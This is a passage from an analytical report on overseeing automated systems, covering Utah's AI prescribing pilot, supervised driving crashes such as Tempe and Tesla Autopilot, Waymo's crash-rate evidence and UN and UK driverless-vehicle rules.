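Some critics accept AI prescribing in principle but object to the order of events. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing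 pilot*. She also warns that a company may change a tool substantially once regulators have accepted it.

The doctors' objections led to changes, though supporters of AI prescribing point out that the doctors may have an economic interest in keeping this work. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, started an independent evaluation, and set up a joint working group with the board. In May the AI policy office proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice, and no longer applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements.

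Seven months after the launch, the project was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires a doctor to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If the company checked only the sample, the state would have detailed evidence on about 100 of those patients instead of 1,000.

### Finding out about a failure

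If a California insurer's clinicians began approving unjustified denials, SB 1120 would not automatically produce a statistic that revealed it. Regulators could inspect the insurer's records, but they would need a reason to look. In the Cigna case, the public learnt of the problem from journalists.

Utah would quickly notice if its reviewing doctors began to disagree with the AI more often. In the third stage, a monthly random sample could still give a fair estimate of how often they disagree, as long as the doctors read carefully. Inserting a few unsafe renewals into the review queue would test whether they do.

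Utah is much less likely to notice an error that both the AI and the doctors make. A patient injured by a renewed drug may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic, and the company has to report only the harm it knows about. It also does not alert the patient's regular doctor to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the renewal appears in Surescripts. The state could find some of these injuries by comparing the hospital admissions of Doctronic's patients with those of similar people who renewed the same drugs in the usual way. That comparison would also show whether easier renewals prevent illness by helping people keep taking their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* found no robust evidence of this benefit after three months.

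California could measure wrongful denials without weakening its rule. Each year the state could have independent doctors reassess a random sample of each insurer's denials, including those nobody appealed, and publish the share they would have approved. If the doctors reviewed 1,000 files per insurer and found that 10% of denials were wrong, that figure would be accurate to within about two percentage points, precise enough to identify an insurer whose reviewers were signing denials without examining them.

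## Cars that a driver must supervise

In many new cars, software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and, if something goes wrong, takes over by braking, steering or switching the system off. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The driver is on the loop and may have only two seconds to act, whereas a doctor in Utah's trial can take as long as a case needs.

Tesla calls the most advanced version of its driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that nearly 2.9 million Teslas have had it. Few other human oversight requirements apply to so many people without professional training.

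### Why drivers stop watching

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The board cites research showing that people miss more failures when failures are rare, so they tend to watch a better system less closely. In one of the experiments it lists, published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Participants whose automation was consistently reliable caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose automation varied in reliability.

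Drivers also need time to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, in which a car at 60 miles per hour covers some 240 feet. People holding a phone or looking at something else took longer. These studies generally measure from the moment the car signals the driver to take over. If the software fails to detect its own mistake, it gives no warning, and the driver must first notice the problem. Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2021) found that Tesla drivers looked at the road less just before they switched off Autopilot, the company's older and simpler system, than just afterwards.

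Better software can therefore make a car more dangerous if the driver becomes complacent, just as the operators' complacency outweighed the improvement in the AI in the hypothetical nuclear example. If a new version makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five of them instead of one in 100, the car crashes twice as often.

### The Tempe crash

In 2018 Uber was testing cars in Tempe, Arizona, that it hoped would eventually need no driver, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* names the employee as Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB reconstructed the six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez.

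| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
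| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

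Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the software did not alert the operator during that second. If the hardest braking the engineers allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gently, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

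Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Even if none of those trips had produced an emergency, the rule of three would show only that the chance of one was below about 4% per trip, but a driver can feel certain after that many uneventful trips that nothing will happen.

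The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend. That is less than the average in the takeover studies, though many of their participants had been busy with something else.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking did not depend on anyone's attention, but Uber had disabled it, along with the collision warning, while its own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar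 results on a test track.

Uber could also have found out that its operators were not watching. It had cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Vasquez had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

### Who took the blame

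The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

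The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the older example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for aircraft that software flies most of the time. An Observer column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the safety driver in Tempe.

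The term fits Vasquez only partly. She had some control in the final seconds, and she chose to watch a show while she was supposed to be monitoring the road. But she had no say over the disabled automatic braking, the missing alert or the lack of a second operator. The people who made those choices could reasonably have predicted that a lone operator would sometimes stop paying attention, yet they faced no criminal charges. If a company can reduce its own liability by putting a person in charge of catching errors, it has less reason to find out whether that person can do it.

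### Autopilot and its recall

NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse apparently contributed. It called Tesla an outlier in the industry for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with software that would operate almost anywhere.

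In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update. The update made warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy four months later, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By early May 2024 the agency had identified 20 crashes after the update.

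Those 20 crashes show that the update did not completely solve the problem. To determine whether it helped, NHTSA would need the number of miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that Autopilot had "failed him", and recovered data showed that the software had plotted a path directly through the couple, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

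In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The victims' lawyers had argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the system could do. Tesla objected that "auto manufacturers do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

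The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. Its supporters include the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

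Unlike the prosecution in Tempe, the jury's verdict divided responsibility between the driver and the company that designed the system. If the verdict stands, carmakers will have a financial reason to make sure drivers can supervise their systems. But the verdict took more than six years to reach, and it applies to software that Tesla has since replaced many times.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

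NHTSA has been running at least two defect investigations of FSD. In October 2025 it began examining traffic violations, such as running red lights. The agency had 58 reports at the start, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025), and about 80 by December (EVMagz). It is also examining whether FSD gives drivers adequate warning.

The other investigation concerns poor visibility, such as glare or dust in front of the car's cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal (KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). NHTSA will test whether FSD can detect that its view is impaired and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes reviewed so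 far, FSD had either failed to detect the problem or given no alert until immediately before impact (filing quoted in TechYes' *Tesla full self driving nhtsa probe march 2026*, 2026), when a driver who needs 2.7 seconds can do little.

NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). As of March, it was also looking into whether Tesla reports crashes properly, according to Electrek. It has closed a 2022 investigation into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, because it found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Uber had held back its own software's brakes to avoid unnecessary braking.

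Fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot or FSD continue. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three in federal records whose details are withheld from the public. A month earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported a similarly redacted case in which a man died. The fact that the software was engaged does not mean it was at fault. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home, federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

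### Keeping the driver attentive

Monitoring drivers is one way to keep them supervising the car. Autopilot originally sensed slight pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking up. A camera can track the driver's eyes. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away for several seconds, then alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second operator back in each car.

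A private owner has no supervisor, so the car has to enforce the rule that the driver must supervise it, and a manufacturer selling convenience may not want to be strict. Elon Musk said in late 2025 that an update to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software allowed texting in some driving situations. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 11 of 14 partly automated systems as poor. Drivers also learn what a system will tolerate. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people together drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot in a month and triggered nearly 3,900 warnings. They became quicker at responding to the warnings, but some just nudged the wheel and went back to what they were doing. A camera makes that harder, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

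Manufacturers can also restrict where the software works. The victims' lawyers in the Benavides case argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Such a restriction might have prevented that crash, but it would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber's software already worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

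Both remedies are prescriptive, and a regulator could test whether they work. It could have ordinary owners drive on a closed track for an hour or two, then make the software fail without warning and count how many react in time. Repeating the test with people who had used the system for a year would show how much attention declines with familiarity.

### Crash rates without mileage

NHTSA does not measure the crash rate of driver and software together. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was active within 30 seconds before the crash, but not how many miles their customers drive with the software on. The agency describes the crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies.

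Tesla publishes comparisons of its own, and its executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a person. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to dispute these claims. They made four main criticisms:

- Tesla counts crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compares them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder ones.
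- It compares its cars with all cars on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counts a crash as involving FSD only if the software was active within the last five seconds. A driver who takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre six seconds before impact therefore disappears from the FSD figures.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data.

Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with other cars' tow-away crashes could by itself produce a large difference. If ordinary cars had two tow-away crashes and one airbag crash per million miles, a Tesla with one airbag crash per million miles would look twice as safe even though it was equally safe. Drivers may also switch FSD on mainly where driving is easy, which would make it look even safer. The senators' criticisms show that Tesla's figures are not enough to determine whether FSD is safer or more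 dangerous than ordinary driving.

Even an accurate crash rate for supervised cars would not show how the software performs alone, because it leaves out every crash that a driver prevented. The number of times drivers take over does not help much either because, like an override rate, it falls both when the software improves and when drivers stop watching.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Tesla could offer FSD free to a random half of the owners who ask for it, make the others wait a year, and report every crash in both groups, whether the driver or the software was driving. Then it would not matter when drivers took over or which roads they chose for the software. If each group had 100,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a month, and there was one airbag crash per million miles, each group would have about 1,200 such crashes in a year. That would be enough to detect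 a 15% difference in these crashes, though probably not a difference in deaths.

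## Driverless cars judged by crash rates and safety cases

Waymo runs taxis in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes how many miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Unlike the crash rate of supervised cars, this rate isn't lowered by drivers correcting the car's mistakes. But serious crashes are rare, so it can take a very long time to record enough of them to estimate their rate reliably.

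### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

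That is the minimum, because any death during the test raises the number of miles needed. The table gives that number for deaths and for more common events.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
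| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* replies that a much safer car needs fewer miles to demonstrate its safety. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have about a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, compared with 9% for a car only 20% safer.

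Another reply, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a system safety mailing list, objects that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a car's safety before it reaches the road. Road miles add to that confidence. Suppose earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, and leave a 10% chance that it is only as safe as they are. About 76 million miles without a death would then raise the confidence to 95%. But if the tests were misleading and the 90% was wrong, the 95% would be wrong too.

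Kalra and Paddock wanted developers to supplement driving with simulation and other tests, and governments to write rules that change as pilot projects produce evidence. They did not conclude that regulators should wait for billions of miles of driving. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. In 1994 the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, more than 50% higher than in 2013.

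### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its crash figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
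| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to a predicted 169.

Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure assumes a fleet with no deaths and compares it with driving on every kind of road in the country. Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes but does not compare them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

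### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

They then give more weight to human crash rates in the areas where Waymo drives most. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre. If they do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs and the rest in the centre, their average is three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a benchmark of five.

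Waymo then raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half to account for unreported crashes, because a federal study estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The federal estimate is national, and reporting rates in Waymo's cities may differ. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

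Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so it has to compare its rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo's rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

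Some differences remain, since the benchmark does not account for the time of day and Waymo's current cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Human drivers have older cars on average, but this seems to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

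### A check by the insurers' institute

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in July 2026, handled unreported crashes differently. The researchers read the crash descriptions that driverless-car companies had sent to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers counted a crash only if they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police.

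Over about 50 million miles, 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met this criterion. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

The judgement was subjective, and the descriptions often lacked detail, but it would take many mistakes to change the conclusion. The researchers dismissed 308 reports about Waymo's driverless cars as too minor, and about 139 of those (45%) would have to be real police matters for Waymo's rate to equal the human one.

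The results varied by city.

| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so one fewer crash would have halved it. In San Francisco, the figure for human drivers covers a wide area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself. The 35% may therefore understate Waymo's advantage.

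The two methods find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% by Waymo's and 81% by the institute's. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is two and a half times the institute's 1.49, because Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets. But Waymo also counts many minor injuries that the institute left out. The similar results are good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do, although both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

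The results for smaller groups are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists. That rate was 19% above the human rate, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's own data, with over five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Neither study covers other companies' cars.

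### What crash rates leave out

A driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance can cause a patient's death without hitting anything, and crash databases do not record the delay. Waymo's comparison also leaves out any collision in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed. Police data omit such collisions for human drivers too, so the comparison is fair but incomplete. A regulator interested in total harm would need records of blocked emergency vehicles and of how long stalled cars stayed in the road.

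Averages can also hide failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but thousands of cars may run the same software. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a confirmation request to a person first, and so many cars sent requests at the same time that replies were late.

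Remote assistants answer such requests. According to Waymo, they give the software additional information in difficult or unusual situations, and an outside audit found that the arrangement meets industry best practice. Because the assistants are part of the system, the crash rate already includes their effect, good or bad. But the rate applies only to the staffing and communication links in place when it was measured. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more assistants, its safety could change even if the software stayed the same. Federal crash data do not distinguish an assistant who gives advice from an operator who steers the car remotely, and Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two.

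A rate per mile does not show who bears the risk either. Pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless taxi have not chosen to take that risk, unlike its passengers. The taxis also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside when they crashed. Having fewer people in the cars is a real benefit, but it does not show how well the software drives.

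Total harm depends on which trips the taxis replace. A taxi trip that replaces a train journey adds some crash risk, however good the software is. One that replaces a drive reduces the risk of injury crashes, unless the taxi covers more than about five and a half times as many miles, including those driven empty. Waymo is therefore not quite right to argue that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%.

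### The UN regulation

A crash rate can only describe cars that are already on the road, but someone has to decide beforehand whether to allow them there. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for making that decision (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One version of the rules is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and a second also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

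The general standard is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe what a manufacturer must do to meet it:

- Run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the life of the vehicle. Auditors check it.
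- Write a safety case for the vehicle.
- Test in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- Monitor the vehicles in service, report on their performance and record safety data on board.

A safety case might claim, for example, that a car gives way to ambulances. The argument could be that it detects sirens and lights early enough to pull over, and the evidence would come from all three kinds of test. Simulation can repeat a rare situation thousands of times with small variations. Track tests show whether the real car behaves like the simulated one, and driving in traffic reveals situations nobody thought to simulate. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A reviewer would have to ask how realistic the simulated drivers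 were, which is why the UN rules also set criteria for the credibility of simulations.

The rules set few numerical targets for cars. According to an official summary of the UN talks in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This is sensible because the same regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, which have very different crash rates, and because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass a fixed track test. RAND's calculation also shows that no manufacturer could demonstrate that a vehicle stays below a maximum death rate before selling it.

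The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) welcomed the draft because it was performance-based rather than prescriptive. It is also partly management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, because the manufacturer studies its own hazards and chooses much of the evidence. The result depends heavily on who reviews that evidence. The reviewer will be an approval authority under one version and may be a designated assessor under the other (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the same car matches a careful driver, and UN experts have been drafting guidance to make reviewers' decisions more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes an early version of this guidance.

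UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after adoption. The British government's estimate of early 2027 looks more likely, because the United Nations (2026) notice explaining how countries can opt out is dated 30 July.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has written a similar standard into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles and use them to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

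1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
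10. suit the places where it will operate.

The sixth and eighth principles cover two of the matters that crash rates leave out.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If these drivers accounted for 5% of all miles and crashed ten times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate would be 45% higher than the careful drivers' rate. A driverless car that crashed 20% less often than average would then still crash 16% more often than a careful driver.

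Waymo's crash figures are of limited use as evidence in Britain. They show that its cars crash less often than average drivers in a few US cities, but the tenth principle asks for a comparison with British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo does compare its software in simulation with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. It can't, however, calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

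Partly for this reason, the draft sets no numerical target. The government adds that Britain has no large driverless fleets to supply data, that some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help with the first authorisations. The draft therefore describes behaviours that examiners can test. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles.

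The government believes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, which is plausible but unproven. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles an hour of traffic well will probably handle other situations sensibly, but software may fail in ways no examiner would think to look for. Uber's car in Tempe discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her, a fault that many hours of ordinary driving might not have revealed.

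In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because vehicles might not reach it. The government rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one and because it could delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay has some force, since people would do more of the driving in the meantime, but it assumes that vehicles authorised under the lower standard are safer than the drivers they replace.

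The transport secretary must publish an annual report on how self-driving vehicles perform, including whether they meet both of the Act's aims. The draft left open which measurements the report would use. The Act also provides powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and sets up independent investigations. The consultation closed in September 2026. The government had promised to publish a summary of the responses and to consult separately on the details of authorisation.

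### What a regulator needs

The most basic requirement is data, but NHTSA requires companies to report only driverless crashes, not mileage, as it does for supervised cars. Waymo volunteers its mileage and other operators do not. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody outside those other companies can therefore tell how often their cars crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory monthly mileage reports for each location, one clear record per crash, and a ban on companies redacting entire descriptions. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin, and they think reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Meanwhile, to reduce the burden on companies, NHTSA (2026) proposed streamlining the crash reporting requirements while keeping them for another three years. That may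 remove trivial incidents from the data, but it would not require companies to report mileage.

The regulator also needs enough statistical skill to question a company's benchmark and to notice when a fleet becomes more dangerous. Waymo's published rates combine many versions of its software, so a bad update might barely change them after years of good results. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and an update doubles its rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. In four weeks the regulator would see about 21 such crashes instead of 11, which would rarely happen by chance. If the rate of serious crashes doubled from Waymo's current level, the fleet would have one about every 11 weeks instead of every 23, and the regulator could need years to be sure that the rate had changed. The regulator therefore has to monitor minor crashes and near misses too.

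Someone must also be able to take driverless cars off the road. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should decide such matters, not a single incident or viral video. Such data is a sound basis for judging average safety, but one crash can expose a fault that every car in the fleet shares. In Cruise's case, there was also no public mileage figure from which to calculate a crash rate.

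Suspending a fleet can lead to more injuries if its cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 50 more injury crashes than the fleet in the example over the 16 million miles it covers in four weeks. A regulator should therefore also be able to order lesser measures while it investigates, such as a return to the previous software or a ban on driving near schools.

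## The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits on dangerous failures for decades, and flying has become very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, puts the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The 737 MAX was assessed against such limits and passed, but two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

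Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed fixed rules that engineers had written. But like many people who oversee AI, the pilots were on the loop, and Boeing relied on them to step in if the software went wrong.

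### A limit for each kind of failure

Manufacturers class each possible failure by how much harm it could do. The worse the class, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these approximate limits:

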